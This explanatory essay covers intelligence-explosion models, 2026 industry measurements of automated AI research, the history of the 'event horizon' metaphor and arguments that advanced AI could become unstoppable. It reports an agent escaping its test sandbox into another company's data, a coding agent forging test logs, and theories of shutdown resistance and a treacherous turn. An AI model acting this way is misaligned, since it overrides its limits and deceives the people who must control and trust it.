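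As with r, the threshold for each kind of progress is one. Capability scored 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency scored only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range of every input, an explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 draws. He warns that this figure is how often his chosen ranges produce an explosion, not the probability of one. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

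The simulation is more useful for identifying what people would need to know. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. AI companies could probably narrow this range using their own records, whereas outsiders have to infer the rate of progress from the prices of publicly available models.

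The high score for capability may be too high, because METR's tasks are cleaner than real research. If AI doesn't get better at choosing research directions as its time horizon grows, people's share of the work will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli assumes. He also leaves experiments and training runs out of the model, so a shortage of chips could still prevent an explosion that occurs in one of his draws.

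### Chip technology and chip production

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and the power stations and mines that supply them. So far, only the software loop has produced any feedback.

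These loops run at very different speeds. A company can copy new software to all its computers within hours. A new chip design has to go through a factory before anyone can use it, and a new factory takes years to build. An explosion that depended on factories would give people much more warning than one that happened in software, and more companies and countries would have to take part.

The slower loops could still matter if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop through money, in which better AI earns more revenue and the company spends it on chips and data. In their model, the loops' strengths add up, and growth accelerates if the total is more than one. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade on its own, but if spending on chips and data added 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging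 AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, so the software models simplify by assuming a fixed supply of chips.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to technology in general and predicts that rapid industrial growth would follow. It gives thinking a 70% weight in research and physical inputs such as laboratories the other 30%. With a thousand times as much thinking and no new laboratories, research effort would rise about 126-fold. This figure depends on how easily thinking can replace laboratory work. If every new idea needed its own physical experiment, research effort would not rise at all. The paper accepts that results may lag research by a few years, but argues that this would delay a century's worth of progress in a decade rather than prevent it.

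### What companies measured in 2026

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much research AI does. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI had automated each. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of the work with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals, not the list of tasks.

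An increase from 1% to 26% in five months doesn't imply a similar increase in the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people spent the time they saved on the remaining 74%, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, they would finish ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, when AI takes over the last and probably hardest tasks.

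Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated in November is close to a doubling, but METR attributed only part of it to AI.

Other evidence from the companies shows heavy use of AI more clearly than faster progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was writing code faster than Anthropic's staff could check it, so human review had become the constraint. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, discusses an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending doesn't measure research output, though a company would be unlikely to pay that much without getting some benefit.

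Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to do. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in this comparison, Claude models from 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. These results are relevant to research taste, which people often name as the last obstacle, although a single decision is easier to judge than a research programme.

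AI did less well on a task that people had already optimised. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a recent record, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging apples. In this model, agents help a great deal on a new problem, but they soon run out of improvements they can make unless they also become more capable.

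### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r = 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining only if those 4.5 points double the amount of research done, so each point has to increase it by about 15%.

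They then roughly estimated how much each point had added to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. If productivity then quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added 9%, below the threshold of 15%. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

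The fourfold gain is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also describes only staff productivity, and research needs chips as well, so the effect on research as a whole should be smaller still. Both corrections make the loop look weaker. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They conclude that the loop wasn't self-sustaining but don't rule out that it soon could be.

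The 15% threshold is as uncertain as r. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% estimate would be enough to meet it. People who agree about what happened at Anthropic can therefore disagree about whether an explosion has begun, because they assume different rates of efficiency growth.

Ramez Naam sees the slow growth in what OpenAI's agents can do reliably as a sign that the explosion isn't happening. This is a good argument against the claim that AI can already replace researchers, but a weaker one about the future. In the models described here, the share of automated work can rise for some time before overall progress speeds up much.

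An acceleration might also be too narrow for most people to notice. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves rapidly at writing and testing algorithms, where a program can check the results, but not at most other work. The software loop needs only those narrow skills to keep going. Mathematics and coding could then advance rapidly while the rest of the economy grows at its ordinary rate. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities, though a breakthrough in how AI learns could turn the narrow acceleration into a broad one.

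### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, says that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months or less. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026) reports that the researchers thought AI could, within two years, do most research projects that now take months.

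Going from thousands of researchers to millions, roughly a thousandfold increase, would speed up research by less than a thousandfold. If doubling the workforce makes research 1.41 times as fast, a thousandfold increase makes it about 32 times as fast, and a year of progress takes less than two weeks. If doubling makes research only 1.19 times as fast, the total speed-up is less than sixfold, and a year of progress takes about two months. Either pace would compress years of progress into months, at least at first. How long it could last again depends on r.

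The paper matters more for who signed it than for new evidence about r. GovAI calls the evidence preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, and that the paper lists hardware limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns as factors that could slow or prevent an explosion. These scientists were asking for government oversight of their own employers, which is harder to explain as marketing, though people at AI companies may exaggerate how powerful their products will become.

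Clark had earlier given a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective computing, which combines chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. These forecasts, made months apart, are compatible because an AI that can build its successor might do so no faster than people would. If r is below one, each successor would also take longer to build than the last.

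## Where does the "event horizon" come from, and what did it mean?

Vinge thought that nobody could foresee the world after the creation of superhuman intelligence, and other writers began to call this limit an "event horizon". They borrowed the phrase from the physics of black holes, where the event horizon is the point of no return and prediction fails at the singularity inside it. Writers on AI have often merged the two, and in doing so have turned a claim about the limits of prediction into a claim that AI cannot be stopped.

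### The physics

A black hole forms when gravity packs matter so densely that not even light can escape. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, there is a singularity at its centre, where density becomes infinite and the equations no longer work. Stephen Hawking wrote that at this point "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down", a line the writer and editor Stewart Brand (1999) quotes in his essay *The Singularity*.

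A black hole's event horizon surrounds its singularity. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would be about 3 kilometres from the centre. An article in the magazine *The Sun* describes it as a sphere that anything can enter and nothing can leave. The horizon has no solid surface, and general relativity still applies there, so a physicist can calculate what happens to an object that falls through.

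What happens to a traveller falling into a black hole depends on the black hole's size. One with the mass of ten Suns would pull so much harder on the traveller's feet than on their head that it would tear the traveller apart before they reached the horizon. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has the mass of about four million Suns, and the stretching force at its horizon would be roughly a ten-thousandth of the traveller's normal weight. They could cross without noticing anything, but nothing they did afterwards could keep them from hitting the singularity within about a minute.

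No instrument on a traveller's ship could detect the moment it crossed a black hole's event horizon. The horizon is the boundary of the region from which light will never escape, so its exact position depends on what falls in later. A distant observer wouldn't see the crossing either, because the ship would seem to slow down near the horizon, turn redder and fade from view.

People probably merged the two features because no information can leave the horizon, so it limits what people outside can know as well as marking the point of no return. But the horizon doesn't make the outside world less predictable. Most physicists suspect that every singularity formed by a collapsing star lies behind a horizon, which would keep the failure of prediction at the singularity from affecting anything outside.

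*Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from autumn 2026, merges the idea of a point where models fail with that of a point from which there is no going back. It begins with the breakdown of space-time at a singularity, moves on to Vinge's idea that old models would have to be discarded, and then asks whether we are reaching "that point of no return".

### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's black hole

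The earliest text in this history, Ulam's 1958 recollection of von Neumann, has nothing to do with black holes. It was published about nine years before physicists began to use the term "black hole" widely. Both men were mathematicians, and in mathematics one kind of singularity is called an "essential singularity". Arbitrarily close to one, a function comes near every possible value. Nobody knows whether von Neumann meant anything so exact. In the sentence that Vinge quotes, Ulam says only that beyond the singularity human affairs, "as we know them, could not continue", and he doesn't mention prediction.

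Vinge added the idea that people couldn't know what would come next. In a 2001 interview quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, he took von Neumann to mean that progress would make the situation "unknowable". He also recalled that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

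In that column, Vinge wrote that history would reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was comparing it to the centre, where the singularity is, not to the event horizon. His concern was whether people could understand the world after the transition, and he used fiction as an example. He thought a novelist who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress and keep the story's world intelligible.

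His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) turns this problem into a mystery. As Brand describes it, the characters are cut off from time inside devices called "bobbles", and come out to find that everyone else has disappeared. They work out that innovations that used to take years had begun to take months and then days, until the record stops. They call what happened the Singularity, meaning that "extrapolation breaks down" and only models beyond human intelligence would still work. Because the characters missed the event, they know little more about it than the reader does.

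In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that technically careful science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to lie behind the wall. Vinge also called the change a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and argued that nobody could prevent it. He therefore believed in both a limit of prediction and something like a point of no return, but for different reasons. He attributed the limit to the difficulty of imagining smarter minds, and thought competition between people made the change inevitable.

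### Brand's "event horizon"

A revised version of the essay appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Brand had invited Vinge to write for an earlier issue that he guest-edited, and Vinge later sent him this version. Brand wrote that Vinge's vision of a singularity had haunted him since he came across it in *Marooned in Realtime*. In his introduction, he wondered whether people were approaching "a metaphorical 'event horizon' beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable". This is the earliest use of the phrase in this sense found so far, though there may well be earlier ones. The event horizon of a black hole is a point of no return, but Brand used the term for Vinge's wall, which is about being unable to know what lies beyond it.

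In his 1999 essay, Brand explained the physics of the horizon and the singularity separately, but then used "event horizon" in two ways. The first is the time beyond which people treat the future as "not just unknown, but unknowable". He thought this attitude was already doing harm, because people who can't see far ahead start to admire haste, and conduct that once looked reckless becomes "swift and decisive action". The second is a divide within society. Some people ride the newest technology over the horizon "into invisibility", while the rest feel the technology's pull but can no longer see it. The second use is closer to the physics, because a distant observer also loses sight of whatever falls into a black hole.

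Brand did not think the event was inevitable. He assumed that people would "dodge it or finesse it", and wanted to warn them early so that they could build in correctives. His event horizon was therefore still in the future, since people could not avoid one they had already crossed.

Kurzweil made the comparison popular in *The Singularity is Near* (2005). He wrote that seeing past the singularity is as hard as seeing past the event horizon of a black hole. But he thought people could still reason about life after the singularity, just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having visited one. In the same book, he separately predicted that technology would "irreversibly" transform human life, and a reader could easily connect the two claims. A blog post called *The event horizon is near* suggests that "event horizon" would be a better name for Kurzweil's singularity,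 since he doesn't expect anything to become infinite.

### The 1998 debate over "horizon"

The mailing-list debate that followed Hanson's 1998 discussion included an argument about which word was better. In the selection of posts by Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey argued that people become more intelligent as they approach the singularity and can see further ahead, so the event horizon keeps moving away from them. "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future," he wrote, and nobody will ever reach it. He added that internet users might already seem to be beyond it to people who live without modern technology.

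A participant called den Otter disagreed, in a reply that J. Maxwell Legg quoted in his own post. Den Otter wrote that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it is a real event with a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away.

The two men were describing different things. Lorrey used "event horizon" to mean something like a sailor's horizon, which moves with the ship so that the ship never reaches it. In that sense, nobody could ever truthfully say "we are past the event horizon". A traveller can cross the horizon of a black hole, but can't come back.

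Vinge answered in a message that Hanson forwarded on 19 September. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity as a horizon, and he liked the suggestion that change would continue. But he preferred "singularity" because "horizon" sounded to him like earlier technological changes, to which people had adapted, whereas he expected a change as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish.

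"Horizon" also suggested to him that the same traveller arrives on the other side. He compared the change to a zygote growing into a child, where it is hard to say that the zygote has simply moved along to better things. In an earlier interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, he had said that someone who became a million times bigger would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a zygote, which was "beginning to sound like death again". The interviewer replied that it sounded like birth.

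Vinge also explained the analogy with general relativity in his response to Hanson's commentators. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it. This idea is much weaker than the wall he described in 1993, because it allows for a better model that works.

### Can people predict a smarter mind?

The usual argument for unpredictability doesn't need a black hole. It can be set out in four steps:

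1. Suppose a person could predict exactly what a superior mind would do in every situation.
2. The person could then do the same things.
3. The person would therefore be as capable as the superior mind.
4. So if the mind really is superior, the person can't predict exactly what it will do.

In chess, a player rated 800 points above their opponent can expect to score about 99% of the available points. A spectator who has seen only the ratings can confidently bet on the winner, yet have no idea what the twentieth move will be. If the spectator could predict all the stronger player's moves, they could play equally well by copying them. The argument therefore rules out predicting every move, but not predicting the result. Some moves are also easy to predict. When one player captures a queen, almost anyone can guess that the other will recapture if possible.

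Bostrom's objection to Vinge extends this point beyond chess. He argued that a superintelligence's values and its competitors would make it partly predictable, and he predicted that it would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also distinguished predicting the future from imagining it. A person might correctly predict much of what happens in such a world with no idea what it would feel like to live there.

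In posts by Hal Finney and colleagues, Finney examined the popular comparison of people facing superhuman intelligence to insects facing people. A butterfly can't understand human society, but it avoids large animals, and this often saves it from people with nets. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that people might similarly predict the simple aspects of superhuman behaviour that matter to them. But the butterfly's instinct works because a person with a net behaves like other large animals. It doesn't protect against insecticide, which is new. The comparison therefore gives people some hope of predicting familiar kinds of behaviour, but very little of predicting new methods, which may be more dangerous.

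Hanson thought the comparison with animals was misleading. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas someone could explain at least the general nature of a superior mind to people, who can. Vinge admitted he had no decisive reply, although he still leaned intuitively towards unknowability.

The four-step argument also assumes that people have to predict the mind by reasoning about it, but with software they can sometimes run a copy and watch what it does. A beginner can predict a chess program's next move by giving a copy the same position, if the program always responds the same way. Developers do something similar when they test an AI before release, but this works only if the tests resemble real use and the AI behaves the same in both.

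The chess comparison is weakest when it comes to goals. The spectator knows what a chess player wants because the rules define winning. No such rules define an AI's goals, and Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would have its makers' values assumes that they make no serious mistake in instilling them. Even a known goal may not help much in predicting what an AI will do. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), an OpenAI agent taking a test of hacking ability in July 2026 broke out of its isolated environment and into data belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face, to complete the one task OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had not foreseen that the agent would pursue the task this way.

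### "We are past the event horizon"

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He didn't explain what he meant by "event horizon". The phrase has at least three possible readings, and different evidence would count against each.

| Reading | Does it fit the rest of the essay? | What would count against the claim |
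|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict what comes next | No. Altman gives dated predictions and writes that most of the path ahead "is now lit" | Forecasts of AI's progress keep coming true |
| AI has begun to speed up its own development | Yes. He describes "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" | AI research goes no faster with AI's help than without it |
| People can no longer change the outcome | Mostly no. He wants society to decide the limits within which people use AI | Someone stops or redirects AI development, and the change lasts |

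Altman's own record counts against the reading in which nobody can predict what comes next. He expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, a Chinese article published by 新智元 in July 2026, lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, among the results credited to AI. If such results hold up, he was right, which would be surprising if nobody could predict this period.

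The reading about AI research went beyond the evidence in 2025, when Altman relied on scientists' own reports that AI had made them two or three times more productive. It looks much better supported after the measurements of late 2026. But "event horizon" is then an odd choice of words, since a process that has begun can still be stoppable.

Altman wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", so he may also have meant that the hardest part was over. That would make superintelligence likely if companies keep working on it, but it wouldn't prevent them from stopping.

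Altman's remark that the approach to superintelligence was "much less weird than it seems like it should be" does fit the physics well, since a traveller who falls into a large black hole wouldn't notice anything strange at the horizon either. But this makes the claim harder to test. If people are supposed to notice nothing when they cross, the fact that life feels normal isn't evidence either way. And if the comparison with a black hole were exact, Altman couldn't have learned from any measurement made at the time that he was past the horizon.

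Soon afterwards, a photo caption in the *Fortune* article *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) described the horizon as the point "at which AI begins to improve itself". Kahn thought new research supported Altman. He pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly makes one change to its own code, tests the result and keeps the versions that work. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a programming test, rose from 20% to 50%.

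The agent rewrote the program around a language model but did not train a better model. The experiment is also poor evidence for a point of no return, because the researchers stayed in control. They ran the agent in an isolated environment and kept a record of its changes that it couldn't alter. When it forged logs of tests it had never run, they could see what it had done.

### The declarations of 2026

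In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to an opinion article in Fair Observer. The article reports no definition or measurement from him. If he meant what Vinge meant, an intelligence greater than any human's would already have to exist. His claim would then be false if the best people still outperformed AI in many kinds of intellectual work.

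In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, still short of it, according to IT之家. In July Altman said in a podcast interview that we were now more or less in the singularity, which he and his colleagues had only half-seriously discussed over lunch ten years earlier. ABC News dropped the qualifier in its headline, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and noted below it that he had spoken days after his company's technology hacked another company. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as mostly speculation.

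The next wave came in November, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when, on 22 November, Musk wrote that superintelligence had unequivocally arrived and added "Welcome to the singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

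A correct proof would be an extraordinary achievement in one field, but superintelligence covers nearly all intellectual work. LeCun's examples don't settle the question either, because driving depends partly on physical skills. They are a better objection to the claim that AI can do everything people can. Musk declared in January, July and again in November that the singularity was here, which doesn't fit Vinge's description of an event that begins once.

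The definition had meanwhile become easier to meet. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, says Silicon Valley's leaders believe we have entered a turning point "when AI drives change faster than humans can keep up". Whether we have depends on who has to keep up, and with what. One commentator in Hanson's 1998 discussion thought most people had already reached that point, so meeting this definition can't show that anything special happened in 2026.

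Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, instead relied on how much had happened in one week. His list includes the claimed Riemann proof; rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation, posted five hours apart by Anthropic and OpenAI; and a historian's use of AI to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook in 22 minutes. None of these is an AI building a better AI, so they look more like what Vinge called symptoms of the singularity's approach, which he distinguished from the singularity itself. Those symptoms included the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and the ever faster spread of ideas.

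### How "unpredictable" became "irreversible"

As these declarations spread, journalists and commentators added the claim that the change would be irreversible, which the speakers had usually not made. A commentator in Fair Observer takes Musk's posts as a sign that the decisive moment has come, then predicts that the singularity will destroy humanity's central place in the world in a "radical and irreversible way". 新智元 puts Altman's line about the event horizon next to a warning from *Bloomberg Opinion* that people would permanently lose control of the pace of development once AI could design and train its own successors. Its opening summary combines Altman's and Musk's declarations with the permanent loss of control and an evolution that nobody can pause.

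The same thing happened to Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported this as a warning that humanity was approaching "a technological point of no return". That is a fair summary of what Wang feared, but he was describing a danger that people could still avoid. He added a day later that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

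Being unable to predict something doesn't make it irreversible. A company can cancel a project even if it can't foresee the results. In its strong form, the claim that the future after superintelligence is unknowable conflicts with the claim that it is irreversible. If nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody could know that people would fail to regain control of it. Anyone who believes in a point of no return therefore has to make at least one confident prediction about what happens after it, and needs an argument for that prediction, which the comparison to a black hole can't provide.

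Altman doesn't seem to believe the outcome is settled. In November 2026, seventeen months after he said humanity was past the event horizon, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that he strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. He said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

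## Why might advanced AI become impossible to stop?

The worry that people could lose control of machines is more than a century older than the comparison with black holes. Writers have given four main reasons why nobody might be able to stop advanced AI. Companies and countries may be unable to pause without falling behind their rivals. Events may move faster than people can make decisions. A capable system may have reason to prevent its own shutdown. Society may come to depend on AI too heavily to give it up. Each of these could be true without the others, and a remedy for one may not address the rest.

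### Butler, Turing and Wiener

In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He wrote that machines evolve because people select the ones that serve them best. He expected machines eventually to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", with people living much as horses and dogs live with us. He thought machines would treat us kindly because they would still need us to build, feed and repair them. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and wrote that if this was impossible, it proved "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

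The letter is partly a joke. Butler's example of a vestigial organ is the small bump under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country do what he recommends in the letter. They destroy all machinery in use for 271 years or less, a figure they reach by compromise, and ban new inventions.

In a 1951 BBC radio broadcast that cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, Turing reasoned that thinking machines would never die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. They would soon outstrip us, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In another broadcast that year, he granted that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought we should still feel greatly humbled. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes both broadcasts at length.

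It is unclear how literally Turing meant this. A blog article from Oxford University Press (2018) treats the remarks as ironic, because *Erewhon* is a satire and Turing compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. Gonçalves argues that Turing seriously thought such machines were possible and used irony to mock intellectuals who feared for their own position. In the passages Gonçalves quotes, the pigs and the reference to Butler come from different broadcasts, so one is weak evidence about the tone of the other. Either way, Turing explained why machines might become more intelligent than people, but not why people would then be unable to turn off the power.

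The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that people can always interrupt a machine because they made it. He pointed to programs that learned to play checkers well enough to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, although they were far less intelligent than the programmer in every other way. A machine could therefore escape its designer's effective control long before it became as intelligent as the designer.

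### Can anyone afford to stop?

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would make a singularity impossible to prevent, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that bans it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, and that competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

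Whether competition really forces everyone to continue depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose two companies each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, each gets a benefit worth 50. If either races, there is some risk of a disaster that costs each of them 100. If no disaster happens, a company that races alone gains 100 and its rival gets nothing, while two companies that both race get 50 each. A company can then expect these payoffs:

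| What happens | 10% risk of disaster | 40% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| Only this company races | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 |
| Only its rival races | −10 | −40 |

With a 10% risk, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and companies can't rely much on a promise to pause unless someone punishes those that break it. With a 40% risk, a company that trusts its rival to pause does better by pausing too, since it gets 50 instead of 20. It should race only if it expects the rival to race. The companies then mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of trust once the risk passes 25%.

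Vinge's conclusion fits the first column, but governments in deadly fear would be in the second. His argument is stronger when people disagree about the danger. If nine of ten companies put the risk at 40%, the tenth may still put it at 10% and race, which gives the others a reason to follow.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared an AI catastrophe had hardly considered the obvious option of not building the AI. Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay list valuable technologies that people have developed or adopted more slowly for safety, including nuclear energy, genetic technologies and geoengineering. According to the notes, she also observed that AI researchers are extraordinarily ambitious about what they might build but give up on coordination because it "seems hard".

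In an article for TIME, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Grace also disputed the comparison with an arms race, because the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself rather than one of the racers. The table's prize of 100 for racing alone may therefore not exist. If racing alone were worth only 50, no company would have a reason to race against a rival that had paused, however small the risk.

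People have sometimes coordinated to slow a technology, as in Grace's examples, but that doesn't show they can stop one, and several countries built nuclear weapons anyway. Vinge's claim has no date, so a fifty-year delay would refute his prediction of 2030 but not the claim itself. He also left people more freedom than the claim suggests. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we are the initiators" and can choose the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which nudge is right.

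### Can people react in time?

The argument from speed is that people may be too slow to stop a machine in time, even if there is no rival and the machine isn't hostile. They have to notice that it is going wrong, understand why, and act. Wiener compared the loss of information to ataxia, a condition in which patients with healthy muscles can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their limbs. He wrote that if a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner can switch it off at any time, but may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

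If an intelligence explosion happens, its speed will strongly affect how much time people have to stop it. Suppose a problem doubles in size at regular intervals and becomes irreversible at about a thousand times the size at which people first notice it. That leaves about ten doublings, which take ten months if the problem doubles every month but only ten hours if it doubles every hour. Better monitoring adds limited time, because noticing the problem at half the size gains only one more doubling.

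People don't have to react as fast as a machine if they install an automatic brake beforehand. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes as automated trading programs sold to one another. An automatic mechanism then responded faster than any person could have. According to the US financial regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), it paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the contract's price stabilised and soon began to recover.

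That brake worked because the exchange knew what to measure, controlled the switch and could repair most of the damage afterwards. A company that wanted a similar brake on AI research would have to decide in advance which measurement should trigger it, and catch the problem before the AI had copied itself to computers the company doesn't control. Speed makes a point of no return more likely only when the harm is hard to undo.

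Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure the purpose they give it is the one they want. He imagined a program that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the program might win on points but leave the country destroyed.

### Would an AI resist shutdown?

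Later writers went further than Wiener and argued that a machine with almost any purpose would have reason to stop people from correcting it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) used the example of a robot built to play chess. Even if its designers give it no wish to survive, a robot that can reason about its own situation can work out that it will win no games while it is off, and that extra computers would help it win more. Omohundro argued that it will resist shutdown and try to copy itself onto other machines unless its designers take precautions.

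Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents with very different final goals would share certain subgoals, a thesis he called *instrumental convergence*. These subgoals include staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gaining resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he added the "treacherous turn". An AI with goals its makers would dislike has reason to cooperate while it is weak, since they would otherwise change it or shut it down. It would show its real goals only once nobody could stop it. If that is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a much more powerful system would behave, and people could pass the point of no return without warning.

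Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose that shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among nine others. If we pick the agent's goal at random, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so nine goals out of ten favour staying on. The agent doesn't need to care about survival or power to prefer staying on, because doing so gives it more outcomes to choose from.

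Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, objected that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection, and machines didn't, so intelligence alone wouldn't make machines want to dominate anyone. This is true but doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot has no such instinct and would resist being switched off because it could no longer play chess. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

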